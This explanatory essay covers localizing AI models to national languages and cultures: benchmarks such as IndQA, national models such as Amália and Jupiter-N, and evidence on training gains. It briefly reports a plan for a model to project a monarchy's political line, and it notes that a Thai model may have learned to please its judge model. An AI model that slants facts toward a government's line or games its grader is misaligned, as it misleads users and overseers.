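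OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave, sets limits on localization. Localization may change a model's language, accent and tone, and has to respect local law, but it must not change the substance or balance of the facts the model presents.

Some of the rules apply wherever anyone uses the models. For example, OpenAI says it won't allow their use for persecution, mass surveillance, large-scale manipulation or eroding people's participation in civic life. Other rules, including the one about facts, are commitments for products that OpenAI provides directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. If a law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, the answer must tell the user what type of information is missing and why. It must also identify anything added.

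The rule about facts is hard to apply to a school tutor. A tutor that follows the Estonian curriculum will probably spend more time on Estonian history than ordinary ChatGPT would. Choosing which facts to teach affects their balance, even if every fact is correct.

eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* (2026) summarizes a report by the news site Semafor that OpenAI was developing a special ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group. OpenAI would train its existing model further to use the local Arabic dialect and to restrict content in line with Emirati law and values. One person involved told Semafor that a key goal was to "project a political line consistent with the monarchy's". The standard ChatGPT would remain available in the country and would tell users when a request ran into legal limits.

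If OpenAI offered a chatbot that favoured a government's political line directly to the public, it would break the rule against changing the balance of facts. If G42 ran the chatbot, that rule might not apply, because OpenAI's commitment covers its own consumer products. The rules against manipulation and eroding civic participation would still apply, but it's less clear what they would forbid. The report describes plans, so a finished product could be different.

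The changes OpenAI is considering for India mostly concern the product. Business Standard's *India is shaping how OpenAI builds products, says CTO Vijaye Raji* (2026) reports that OpenAI is exploring a distinct version for the country, with a focus on voice, Android phones and unreliable internet connections. The company is also studying conversations that mix Hindi and English. Voice features are due to reach the country's main languages in stages, the biggest ones first. How quickly OpenAI can add each language depends on how much training data it has, so speakers of smaller languages will probably wait longest.

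### A test written by Indian experts

OpenAI also built IndQA, a test of how well models handle Indian languages and culture. *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes 2,278 questions in 12 languages on ten subjects, including food, law, religion and sport. The languages are Bengali, Gujarati, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Odia, Punjabi, Tamil, Telugu, English and Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English that many Indians speak. The 261 Indian experts who wrote and reviewed the questions included a Telugu actor with over 750 films, a chess grandmaster and a professor of architecture.

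Each question comes with a rubric, a list of things that a good answer should include or avoid. Experts assign each item points according to its importance. A model judge checks the answer against every item, and the score is the points earned divided by the points available.

To see what the weights do, suppose someone asks in Bengali why a traditional lunch may begin with *shukto*, a bitter vegetable dish.

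| A good answer should | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| explain that people think a bitter first course helps appetite and digestion | 6 | yes | no |
| name a bitter ingredient, such as bitter gourd | 2 | no | yes |
| mention that people usually eat the dish at lunch, not dinner | 2 | no | yes |
| Score | 10 | 60% | 40% |

Answer B meets two of the three criteria but scores lower because it never answers the question. The judge doesn't need to know much about Bengali food, since the expert has written down what matters. But an answer would earn no points for a good explanation that the expert didn't think of.

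### Questions that OpenAI's own models failed

OpenAI tried each question on its strongest models at the time, which were GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for some questions, GPT-5. It kept a question only if most of these models failed to give an acceptable answer.

This leaves room for later models to improve, but it makes the scores harder to interpret. Suppose two equally good models each answer 600 of 1,000 draft questions correctly, including 450 that both get right. If the developer keeps only the 400 questions that the first model got wrong, the first model will score 0% on the finished test and the second 37.5% (150 out of 400). IndQA's filter is milder because it depends on several models, but it also lowers the scores of the models used for filtering relative to others. OpenAI acknowledges that this could put its own models at a disadvantage.

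Adda247, an Indian exam-preparation site, lists these scores from the launch in November 2025.

| Model | Score | Part of the filter? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 34.9% | partly |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.3% | no |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.7% | no |
| Grok 4 | 28.5% | no |
| o3 | 28.1% | yes |
| GPT-4o | 20.3% | yes |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 12.1% | no |

GPT-5's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro is too small to mean much, though it might have been larger if OpenAI had not used its own models to filter the questions. The rise in scores from GPT-4o to GPT-5 may be exaggerated, because OpenAI used GPT-4o to filter all the questions and GPT-5 to filter only some. The rise from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o is more convincing, because the filtering put only GPT-4o at a disadvantage.

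All these models now have stronger successors. OpenAI said it looked forward to sharing results for future models, but it does not appear to have published newer scores.

GPT-5 scores 34.9% on OpenAI's test for India and 91 on Artificial Analysis' *Hindi Language*, an index of reasoning in Hindi that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview leads with 94. The two tests differ in subject and in how their makers chose the questions, so the gap between GPT-5's scores does not measure missing cultural knowledge. The 34.9% also does not mean that GPT-5 fails two thirds of ordinary questions about India.

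IndQA also can't show which Indian language a model handles best, as OpenAI warns, because the questions differ between languages. If a model scored 40% in Tamil and 30% in Odia, it might be worse at Odia, or the Odia questions might be harder. The two exam studies avoided this problem by asking the same questions in two languages.

The filter makes such a ranking even less reliable. Suppose experts write 300 equally hard questions in each of two languages, and the filtering models can answer 240 in the first language and 90 in the second. The filter then leaves the 60 hardest questions in the first language and 210 in the second, many of them fairly ordinary. A later model could score higher in the second language even though it still works less well for its speakers. Comparing an old and a new model in the same language is safer, and OpenAI plans to use the test this way.

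The test covers only ten of India's 22 official languages, and mostly those with many speakers. *IndicParam* (2025) tested models on Indian languages with less text available, and the best model, GPT-5, averaged 45%.

### How suggestions changed what Indians wrote

A model that knows too little about a culture can also change how people from that culture write. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) tested this with 60 lifelong residents of India and 58 lifelong residents of the United States.

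Each participant wrote four pieces in English, each at least 50 words long. Three were about a favourite food, a favourite public figure and a favourite festival or holiday, and the fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Thirty-six Indians and 29 Americans were randomly assigned to receive suggestions from GPT-4o. Whenever they paused typing for a tenth of a second, the model proposed up to ten words, which they could accept by pressing a key.

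The model was not told where the writer lived, and its first suggestions were usually Western. It always suggested pizza or sushi first for food, and Christmas first for festivals. It adapted once the writer typed something that pointed to India.

The suggestions cut the average time per piece from 278 seconds to 180 for Indians and from 232 to 161 for Americans. Indians accepted a larger share of the suggestions they saw, 25% against 19%, but gained less speed from each one.

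To measure how similar two pieces were, the researchers turned each into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its content. They then calculated the cosine similarity of the two lists, u and v:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The similarity is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they point in unrelated ones. The average similarity between an Indian and an American piece on the same topic rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them.

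That alone doesn't show which group moved towards the other, so the researchers compared Indians who had suggestions with Americans who did not, and Americans who had suggestions with Indians who did not. Suggestions brought Indian writing closer to unassisted American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and American writing closer to unassisted Indian writing by 0.12. The Indians moved further, but both shifts were small. The statistical tests overstate how certain these results are, because they treat thousands of pairs as independent when each piece of writing appears in dozens of them.

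In another experiment, the researchers trained a program to tell whether an Indian or an American had written a piece. Its accuracy was 90.6% for pieces written without suggestions and 83.5% for those written with them. On the emails alone, which didn't have to mention food or festivals, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60.0%. That is barely better than always answering "Indian", which would have been right 55% of the time because 36 of the 65 people with suggestions were Indian. Better grammar probably doesn't explain the drop, because the suggestions reduced errors by a similar amount in both groups.

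The content changed too. One Indian writing about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family, while another with suggestions wrote about lights, sweets, gifts and a time "filled with happiness and warmth". Three Indians with suggestions named sushi as their favourite food, but none without suggestions did. An Indian public figure was the choice of 44% of those with suggestions and 54% of those without, though in groups this small the difference could be chance.

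GPT-4o is an old model, and a localized product could tell the model which country the writer is in. That would probably stop it from suggesting pizza and sushi, but might not restore the detail in people's writing. Indians who wrote about biryani without suggestions described regional recipes and the pickles and chutneys that go with the dish, while those who had suggestions often called it rich, flavourful or aromatic.

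### Two national models

People in a country can adapt a model themselves instead of using a localized global one. Such a "national" model is usually built on one made elsewhere, as EstLLM was on Meta's Llama.

Portugal launched its own language model in July (Jungco, 2026, *Portugal Launches ‘Amália,’ an Open-Source AI Model Built for European Portuguese*). Far more Portuguese text comes from Brazil than from Portugal, so models tend to write Brazilian Portuguese. For example, a model may use the Brazilian word for train, *trem*, where someone in Lisbon would write *comboio*.

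In *AMALIA Technical Report*, Simplício, Vinagre and colleagues (2026) started from EuroLLM, an open European model with 9 billion parameters. They took 195 terabytes of raw material from Portugal's web archive, removed sites with Brazilian addresses and filtered the rest, which left 5.8 billion tokens. They then repeated the last phase of EuroLLM's pretraining with this text and about 100 billion tokens of other material. Finally, they used supervised fine-tuning and DPO to turn the model into an assistant.

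The table's first results column shows how consistently each model wrote European Portuguese when told to, as graded by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The second is from a test in which models completed 70 sentences by choosing between a European and a Brazilian word. The last two are from Portugal's national school exams.

| Model | Writes European Portuguese | Chooses the European word | Exams, multiple choice | Exams, written answers |
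|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amália, 9 billion parameters | 95.9 | 67.1 | 68.4 | 66.0 |
| EuroLLM, 9 billion | 70.5 | 58.6 | 55.2 | 56.1 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 88.3 | 21.4 | 81.3 | 76.6 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 18.9 | 28.6 | 82.8 | 77.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 27.8 | 38.6 | 66.7 | 53.8 |

Amália did better than EuroLLM on all four measures, but the two also had different assistant training, so the archive text may not explain the whole difference. On three safety tests, 0.8% to 1.4% of Amália's answers were unsafe, compared with 1.4% to 3.4% of EuroLLM's. Qwen3 and Gemma 3 scored 13 to 14 points higher than Amália on the multiple-choice exams. A Portuguese pupil using Amália would get help in the right variety of Portuguese, but more wrong answers than with Qwen3 or Gemma 3.

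Gemma chose the European word in only 21% of the sentences, well below the 50% expected from guessing, but scored 88.3 when told to write European Portuguese. It can evidently write the variety but uses Brazilian by default, so for some models a standing instruction could achieve much of what national training does, at lower cost. The same instruction had little effect on Qwen3. The comparison excludes the largest commercial models, so it is unknown whether Amália writes better European Portuguese than they do.

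*Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes the second national model, which is for the United Kingdom. The model is based on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, an open model with 120 billion parameters that does not officially support Welsh. The Welsh training text consisted of laws and parliamentary proceedings with their English versions, plus 20,000 conversations that a Qwen model translated from English.

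The model's score rose from 54% to 72% on a 50-question Welsh test of elementary science, a gain of 9 correct answers, and from 56% to 61.25% on a 400-question test of general knowledge, a gain of 21. Either gain could be luck, although it is less likely that both are. With the help of replay, the model's score on English school mathematics stayed at about 94%.

In trial runs on a smaller model, training on official documents raised the Welsh knowledge score only from 29.25% to 30.75%, while a version trained on translated conversations reached 37.5%. Other settings changed between runs, so the comparison is rough. Drayson cautions that the final model may be weaker in informal Welsh and that people have not yet reviewed its Welsh extensively.

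### Frontier models and Indonesian customs

Frontier models can answer questions about a country's customs better than many of its citizens. In *No Shortcuts to Culture*, Permadi, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this with 7,795 questions about Indonesia, each in Indonesian and English. One question is which traditional cloth Mrs Gabe would buy for her daughter-in-law in the region where people perform the Tor-tor dance at important ceremonies. The model has to identify the region as North Sumatra and then choose from three kinds of cloth.

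| Who answered | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in Indonesian | 82.0% |
| GPT-5, in Indonesian | 81.4% |
| Three Indonesian graduates, on average | 70.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters, in Indonesian | 57.6% |
| Merak, 7 billion, trained on Indonesian | 51.1% |
| SeaLLM, 7 billion, trained on Indonesian | 51.0% |

Claude also wrote the clues and helped filter the questions, which could have favoured it, but GPT-5 did about as well. The two regional models are much smaller than the frontier models, so their low scores are weak evidence of what regional training could do for a large model, but they also did worse than a general Llama model of similar size.

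On questions about Bali, West Java and Central Java, which most Indonesians know well, people scored 84% and frontier models 86%. On questions about provinces far from the country's political and economic centre, such as Papua and Aceh, people scored 65% and the models 77%. The three graduates who took the test cannot come from all 11 provinces it covers. The result therefore shows that the models answer questions about the whole country better than a typical educated Indonesian does, but not that they answer questions about Aceh better than people who live there.

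When the frontier models made mistakes, they often chose a famous custom over the one that fitted the situation. Asked about a casual meal out in Aceh, all three frontier models in the study chose an elaborate ceremonial curry instead of the grilled meat that people would eat. For a marriage proposal in West Sumatra, they had the groom's family give money to the bride, although by local custom the bride's family pays.

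### Control and cost

Even if a global model gives better answers, a government may not want to depend on it. Gordon (2026), in *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice*, reports that European governments mostly want to keep personal data at home, while those in the Middle East and much of Asia want a local industry. Smaller economies fear that a foreign supplier could cut them off. Pak-Sun Ting, whose Hong Kong company Votee AI makes a Cantonese model, doesn't want to be "tethered to anybody else who can turn it off".

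Business Today's *The Cheapest AI in the World Is Indian* (2026) reports that American and Chinese models do almost all of India's AI work. It counts only two Indian models among the 257 on sale worldwide.

A country that has downloaded an open model can keep using it whatever the developer does next, but it still needs foreign processors and probably a foreign base model for the next version. In September 2026, for example, the Saudi company Humain presented an Arabic model that the Chinese developer MiniMax had built. Gordon suggests that sovereignty may depend less on control than on choice, so that a country is reasonably safe if it can switch between several suppliers.

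Training a national model in this way takes little processor time or money by the industry's standards. The three stages of Amália's training took about 26,000 hours of processor time and Jupiter-N's single run took 74 hours, compared with 39.3 million hours for Meta's Llama 3.1 models, according to Drayson. Votee trained its Cantonese model for around $250,000. Ting argues that governments don't need the most powerful models.

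These figures don't include salaries or the computers needed to run a model for the public, and those computers could easily cost more than the training. A national team also has to repeat the work when a better base model appears, as the Basque researchers found.

OpenAI can spread its costs over 1.2 billion weekly users. It launched its low-priced Go plan first in India, and Raji told Business Standard that advertising can help support the free tier. A government that builds services on a commercial model avoids training costs but pays per token, which makes some languages more expensive to serve than others.

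### Who decides what counts as local culture

OpenAI writes the basic rules, then works out the local details with a partner, which may be a government. Under the Emirati plans, the monarchy's views would influence the model's answers about politics. Emiratis who disagreed could use the standard ChatGPT, but they could not inspect or retrain the local version.

A national model also leaves these decisions to a few people. For Amália, university researchers chose which websites counted as Portuguese, and a linguist put together 200 examples of grammar, idioms and wordplay. For Jupiter-N, Drayson took descriptions of British customs from an online collection and had Qwen3, a Chinese model, write 1,410 pieces of advice based on them. Nobody has tested whether British people agree with the result.

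Developers also influence what counts as local culture by choosing their own tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that Indian developers mostly report their own results on different tests, and that no Indian test has become a common standard. *Inspect India Evals* (2026) reports that the Indian model Sarvam-M scored 60% on cultural knowledge, while four foreign open models scored between 10% and 30%. But all five scores are multiples of ten, so the test may have had only about ten questions.

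Amália and Jupiter-N are open, so critics can examine them, and anyone who dislikes their developers' choices can train a different version. Openness does not stop a government from training a national model to repeat its political line without telling users. OpenAI has at least promised to label what it leaves out of ChatGPT for legal reasons.

Minorities within a country could lose out under either approach. When Permadi and colleagues asked what a family in North Sumatra does after a burial, all three frontier models answered that it holds prayers at home for seven nights, which is a Muslim tradition. The correct answer was that the family visits the grave to scatter flowers, a Batak Christian custom. Training on more Indonesian text would not necessarily correct this, because most Indonesians are Muslim and probably write much more about their own customs.

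## Why some models gained far more than others

In the main results from the Estonian, Basque, Québec and Persian projects, further training raised one model's score by 42 points and lowered another's by 2.

| Model | Training data | Score in the language or variety | Gain | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian: Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 35.7 billion tokens, 8.6 billion of them Estonian | 54.0 → 69.5, mean of eight tests | +15.5 | English −1.5 |
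| Estonian: Apertus, 8 billion | the same | 63.6 → 68.0, same tests | +4.4 | English +1.5 |
| Basque: Llama 3.1 assistant, 8 billion | about 3.5 billion tokens of Basque, 1 million English instructions | 51.8 → 64.2, mean of 14 tests | +12.4 | English −4.7, Spanish −4.1 |
| Québec: CroissantLLM, 1.35 billion | 30 million tokens of formal Québec text | 27.5 → 35.7, local expressions | +8.2 | French reading comprehension −18.5 |
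| Québec: Qwen2.5, 14 billion | the same | 39.1 → 36.9, same test | −2.2 | – |
| Persian: Llama 3, 8 billion | general Persian data (Dorna) | about 42 → 41, taarof | −1 | – |
| Persian: Llama 3, 8 billion | 532 example replies about taarof | 37.2 → 79.5, taarof | +42.3 | no loss on scenes without taarof |

Gains in different languages aren't comparable, because each project used its own tests. The Persian test covers a single custom, while the Estonian average includes tests ranging from grammar to trivia. Still, the amount of data doesn't explain the differences, since the largest gain came from a few hundred examples. Comparisons within each language are more informative. In Estonian, and also in Québec French, models given the same training gained very different amounts. In Persian, the same model responded very differently to two kinds of training.

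A model that gained far more than others may have started near chance, which left it more room to improve. It may already have been able to do the task in English and needed only enough of the new language to use that ability. It may have learned new words and facts, or it may have learned which of several possible behaviours people wanted.

### Room to improve

Three of the eight Estonian tests (XCOPA, WinoGrande and GlobalPIQA) have two options per question, so guessing would score about 50%. Llama began at 53% to 60% on these tests and gained 20 points on average, which accounts for half of its total gain across the eight tests. Apertus began at 68% to 73% on the same three tests and gained 5 points.

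A model can also have an ability and still score near chance when tested on it. Chen and Jumelet found that Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama assistant assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair in 79% of cases, averaged over 101 languages. When they asked it which sentence was correct, it was right only 57% of the time. Training that only taught such a model to answer the question could therefore raise its score a lot.

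But many models with room to improve don't improve. In *AfriqueLLM*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining several base models on about 26 billion tokens. Most of this was text in 20 African languages. The rest was text in English, French, Portuguese and Arabic, about a billion tokens each of code and mathematics, and a small amount of text that GPT-4.1 had translated into African languages.

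They also tested one of these models, Qwen 3.5 with 4 billion parameters, in languages that the training had left out, such as Ewe, Twi and Wolof. Its average in these languages was 32.3 before training and 32.0 afterwards. A version trained on 50 languages, including these, averaged 48.6 in them and did as well as before in the original 20. Wolof's low starting score left plenty of room for a gain, but the score rose only when the training included Wolof.

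### Abilities that models already had in English

Yu and colleagues gave different base models the same training, so their study is a good test of whether ability in English matters. The scores are averages over tests such as mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge, and the African averages also include translation.

| Base model | English, before | African languages, before | African languages, after | Gain | Change in English |
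|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 59.1 | 40.3 | 47.9 | +7.6 | −2.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 68.1 | 35.3 | 49.4 | +14.1 | −7.5 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 76.9 | 54.8 | 58.8 | +4.0 | −5.7 |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 78.1 | 33.5 | 59.1 | +25.6 | +0.6 |
| Qwen 3, 14 billion | 83.4 | 40.3 | 63.6 | +23.3 | −3.5 |

The models finished in the same order as their English scores. Their starting scores in the African languages predicted their final scores poorly. The smaller Gemma and the larger Qwen both started at 40.3, but Qwen finished almost 16 points ahead.

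Scores on individual tasks suggest why. Llama and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen became about equally good at translation, with Llama rising from 26.7 to 63.6 and Qwen from 21.1 to 62.2. In mathematics, Llama rose from 8.1 to 17.5 and Qwen from 11.2 to 39.7. The two models seem to have learned the languages about equally well, but Qwen seems to have had more mathematical ability to apply in them.

Five models from three families are a small sample, and Qwen may have other advantages. Yu and colleagues note that its developers pretrained it on 119 languages, which may have helped it adapt to new ones more quickly.

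Learning the language was also not enough by itself. When the researchers trained the larger Gemma without the code, mathematics and translated text, its translation score rose from 52.5 to 65.8, but its mathematics score in African languages slipped from 24.1 to 23.8. With that data included, the mathematics score reached 30.9. Yu and colleagues suspect that training on plain text alone made the model lose some of its reasoning ability. The mathematics data could have prevented this loss or taught the model something new, and the experiment can't show which.

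They conclude that the data mixture influences the gain most, but their figures suggest that the choice of base model matters more. Improving the larger Gemma's mixture raised its average on four tests from 45.4 to 47.5. Among the 8-billion-parameter models, using Qwen instead of Llama raised the final average from 49.4 to 59.1. Giving the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 five times as much code and mathematics added only 1.2 points. However, the researchers tested leaving these ingredients out only with Gemma models, so the ingredients might matter more for other models.

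Research on what happens inside models suggests a possible mechanism. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can find the word closest to the numbers at each layer. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think in English?* (2025), Schut, Gal and Farquhar did this with sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. For words that carry much of the meaning, the numbers at the middle layers were often closest to the English word, and the word in the sentence's own language appeared only in later layers.

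If a model reasons in a form close to English, learning Estonian mostly means learning to convert Estonian into that form and back. That would explain how Llama's score on Estonian WinoGrande could rise by 14 points while its English score fell slightly. However, a model's internal representation can be closest to an English word without the model reasoning in English.

### New words and facts

A model can't use its English to recall a fact it never learned in any language. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MSQA* with 1,064 questions about local facts in 11 languages. Each question has one short answer and isn't multiple choice, so guessing rarely works.

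In one experiment, translating the questions into English raised the score only from 21.1% to 25.5%, and giving the models web search results in the original language instead raised it to 25.9%. If the models had known most of the answers but struggled with the languages, translation should have helped far more. The researchers found direct evidence in English for only 43 of the 913 non-English questions, so training mostly on English text would leave many of these facts out.

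Training on local text seems to help. On the 84 French questions, CroissantLLM, a small model built for French and English, scored 13.1%, while a general Qwen model of similar size scored 3.6%. The difference, 11 correct answers against 3, is probably not luck, but it rests on very few questions. The two models also differ in design and training, and Chen and colleagues describe the comparison as evidence of a trend, not a controlled experiment. CroissantLLM also had the lowest starting score of the nine models in the Québec study, so a focus on French doesn't guarantee knowledge of every variety of the language.

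A Swedish study provides better evidence because it compares the same model before and after training. For *Reading the News*, Borggren, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2026) trained Ministral 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model from France, on 14.6 million Swedish news articles. They mixed in code, English and general Swedish text as replay. The model already handled Swedish well, so it mostly stood to gain knowledge.

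The model's score rose from 20.6 to 42.2 on a test of facts about Sweden, where guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100. On newspaper quizzes it rose from 60.1 to 71.4. Its average on seven general Swedish tests fell from 58.7 to 57.4, with the largest drop, from 43.7 to 36.8, on a translated common-sense test. It also got slightly worse at sorting news articles by topic, even though it had been trained on millions of them. The training evidently added facts about Sweden without making the model better at every task in Swedish.

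These figures are for a version trained with LoRA, as the Québec models were. Training all the parameters gave almost the same score on facts, 40.8, but lowered the general average to 45.9. A model can therefore learn facts without losing its other abilities.

Replay was also necessary. In trials on a smaller model, training on news articles alone lowered the average score on a set of newsroom tasks from 39.7 to 37.0, while the full mixture raised it to 41.5.

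Fine-tuning on a modest set of examples is a less promising way to teach a model a language it barely knows. For *Bridging the Gap*, Alhanai, Kasumovic and colleagues (2025) produced about a million words of human translation in eight African languages, covering common-sense problems and medical exam questions, and then trained over 400 model versions. Fine-tuning a model in one language improved its performance by an average of only 5.6%, though it is unclear from the summary whether this is in percentage points or relative terms. Using good rather than poor training data made a difference of 5.4%, almost as much as the average gain.

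Five of the eight languages are also among the 20 in AfriqueLLM, where models gained up to 26 points, so models can improve in these languages. The studies used different models and tests, so the cause of the gap between their results is uncertain. The most likely explanation is that AfriqueLLM's billions of tokens of running text taught models far more vocabulary and grammar than examples of a few tasks could.

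### Choosing among behaviours

A model may need very few examples if its earlier training already covered the language and the custom. Before it was trained on taarof, Llama could already accept or politely refuse an offer, and its responses met the Persian expectation in 37% of cases. The 532 examples only had to teach it when to refuse.

Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai (2026) offer further evidence from Thai in *Typhoon-S*. They turned a general base model, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, into an assistant in two stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning on 340,000 examples, 40,000 of them in Thai. In the second, on-policy distillation, the model wrote some of the answers itself, and training moved its probabilities for each next token closer to those of a stronger model.

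To measure what the Thai examples contributed, the researchers repeated the training without them.

| Test | First stage, with Thai | First stage, without Thai | Both stages, with Thai | Both stages, without Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows instructions in Thai | 73.4 | 57.4 | 76.0 | 72.6 |
| Writes Thai and English in a natural mix | 65.4 | 34.4 | 93.4 | 80.8 |
| Thai exams and regional knowledge | 61.3 | 62.1 | 61.2 | 59.3 |

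After the first stage, the Thai examples had greatly changed how the model answered but had hardly affected its knowledge of Thailand. After the second stage, even the model trained without Thai examples was fairly good at writing and at following instructions. It had learned much of this behaviour from the teacher's answers in English. The Estonian and Basque projects benefited in a similar way from English preference pairs and instructions.

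The researchers then applied the same two stages to ThaiLLM, a base model with 8 billion parameters. Its developers made it by training a larger Qwen3 model on 64 billion tokens of Thai. The last column shows results for Alibaba's own Qwen3 assistant of the same size.

| Test | General base, 4 billion | Thai-trained base, 8 billion | Alibaba's assistant, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai exams and regional knowledge | 61.2 | 67.1 | 63.7 |
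| Conversation in Thai, out of 10 | 6.4 | 7.9 | 7.1 |
| Follows instructions in Thai | 76.0 | 76.5 | 80.5 |
| Mathematics in Thai | 66.9 | 65.9 | 74.0 |
| Programming | 31.2 | 33.5 | 63.4 |

The two models that went through the same training stages follow instructions about equally well, although one is twice as large and was trained on far more Thai text. They differ in their knowledge of Thailand. This fits the idea that assistant training mainly shapes behaviour, while knowledge comes from the base model.

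The comparison is imperfect because the larger model also had a stronger teacher, and its size alone could explain its better exam results. Alibaba's assistant is the right size for a comparison, but it went through much more elaborate assistant training, so the Thai text may not have caused the 30-point gap in programming. A fair test would put the original 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model through the same two stages.

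Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai also compared behaviour and knowledge more directly, using questions about Thai law. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. A model graded the answers. In some runs they also trained the model to predict the next token of legal texts. The published percentages for the model they trained are all consistent with a test of 373 questions, which gives these numbers of correct answers.

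| Qwen3 assistant, 4 billion parameters | From memory | With a tool for searching the law |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22 | 172 |
| Rewards for correct answers | 59 | 275 |
| Rewards and legal texts | 72 | 291 |

Giving the model access to the law helped most, adding 150 correct answers before any training. Training with rewards then added 103 more by teaching the model to search and use what it found. Training on legal texts added 13 correct answers when the model worked from memory and 16 when it used the search tool. Either of these smaller gains could be due to chance, though both were positive. GPT-5 with the same tool got 281 right, so a small model with the right training roughly matched a much larger one on this task. However, the same judge model graded answers in both training and the test, so the small model may have learned to write answers that this judge scores highly.

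Developers can sometimes transfer behaviour without any examples, as the Estonian team did with its chat vector. In the Swedish study, a similar vector raised the LoRA version's average on newsroom tasks from 44.5 to 46.0, but lowered the fully trained version's from 44.1 to 38.6. Borggren and colleagues suggest that full training had moved the parameters too far from those of the model the vector came from. Full training doesn't always prevent a successful transfer, because the Estonian team also used it and its merge worked well.

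### When a weak start predicts a large gain

If two models finish with about the same score, the one that started lower gained more. A weak start therefore predicts a large gain among models that have similar abilities and differ mainly in how well they know the language.

Yu and colleagues describe Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.5, each with 4 billion parameters, as having the same design, but Qwen 3.5 supports many more languages. After the same training, Qwen 3.5's score in the 20 African languages rose from 46.0 to 57.1, while Qwen 3's rose about twice as much, from 31.5 to 54.9. The gap between Llama and Apertus in Estonian also narrowed, from almost 10 points to no more than 2.

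The prediction fails when the models' underlying abilities differ. Llama and the Qwen model of the same size started at about the same level in the African languages, but Llama gained 14 points and Qwen gained 26 because Llama's English is much weaker.

In Québec, scores depended on whether models knew particular expressions and had little to do with ability in English. A low-scoring model could gain a lot only if the new text contained the expressions it lacked and the model could learn them from it. Of the nine models that Khan and colleagues trained on formal text, only CroissantLLM, the weakest, gained more than 1.5 points.

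Chance can also make models that start with lower scores appear to gain more. Suppose two equally good models would each score 50% on a very long test, but happen to score 47% and 53% on a short one. If training changes nothing and both score 50% on a new test, the first will seem to have gained 3 points and the second to have lost 3. Studies with short tests are therefore likely to show this pattern even when training didn't help the lower-scoring models more.

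Before choosing a base model, a team could give each candidate the same test in English and in the national language. A good score in English and a poor one in the national language suggests that the model has an ability that further training could let it use in that language. If both scores are poor, the team probably needs a better base model. The English score is little help in predicting how well the model will learn local facts, so the team should check whether its training text contains them.

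### Safety after language adaptation

Training can weaken a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests as well as strengthen it. Of the four projects in the first table, only the Basque one compared a model's refusals before and after language adaptation. In its 2025 test of 25 dangerous requests, the adapted assistant gave 4 more unsafe answers in Basque than Meta's original did, and 3 more in English.

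Either rise could be due to chance. If both are real, they probably have different causes. Some of the rise in Basque may come from better comprehension, since the original assistant often misunderstood the request. Better comprehension can't explain the rise in English, which the original assistant already understood. The new training probably made the assistant less likely to refuse requests in English.

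Yu and colleagues tested base models on seven tasks, none of them about safety, and the 14 scores that Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai report for their Thai assistants don't measure refusals. A high average in either of these larger studies is therefore no evidence that a model is still safe to use.

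## How to build a test that finds the gaps

A model can do well on a test in Estonian and still serve Estonians badly. The questions may be about life in America, the grader may not know Estonian well, or one group of speakers may get poor answers despite a good average. The test may also use exam questions when people want a conversation, or be run on a large model when the product sends many requests to a smaller one.

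### Translated and native questions

MMLU, one of the most widely used tests of language models, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in English on 57 subjects. Developers often translate it to test models in other languages. For *Global MMLU*, 200 annotators reviewed 2,850 of the questions and marked the 28% that required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the questions that required regional knowledge, 84.9% were about North America or Europe. The annotators marked 68% of the humanities questions but only 2% to 3% of those in science and mathematics. A translated MMLU therefore partly tests knowledge of the United States.

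The ranking of 14 models also changed when they were scored only on the marked questions. An average of 5.7 models per language held a different rank than on the whole sample, compared with 3.4 when only the other questions were used. Some of this difference is expected, because the other questions made up 72% of the sample and their ranking was bound to resemble that of the whole. *Global MMLU* usefully recommends reporting the two kinds of question separately, but a high score on the marked questions still mostly shows knowledge of the West.

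In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann and colleagues examined whether a translated MMLU can nevertheless stand in for tests written in the language. They gave 29 models both kinds of test and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ. If the two tests put C pairs of models in the same order and D pairs in opposite orders, then, leaving ties aside,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones about 0. The third column converts τ into the approximate share of pairs in the same order.

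| Native test | τ | Pairs in the same order | Models in both top fives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish university entrance and professional exams | 0.89 | 95% | 5 |
| Estonian school exams | 0.88 | 94% | 5 |
| Danish citizenship tests | 0.82 | 91% | 3 |
| Estonian questions from INCLUDE | 0.72 | 86% | 3 |
| Facts about Sweden | 0.51 | 76% | 3 |

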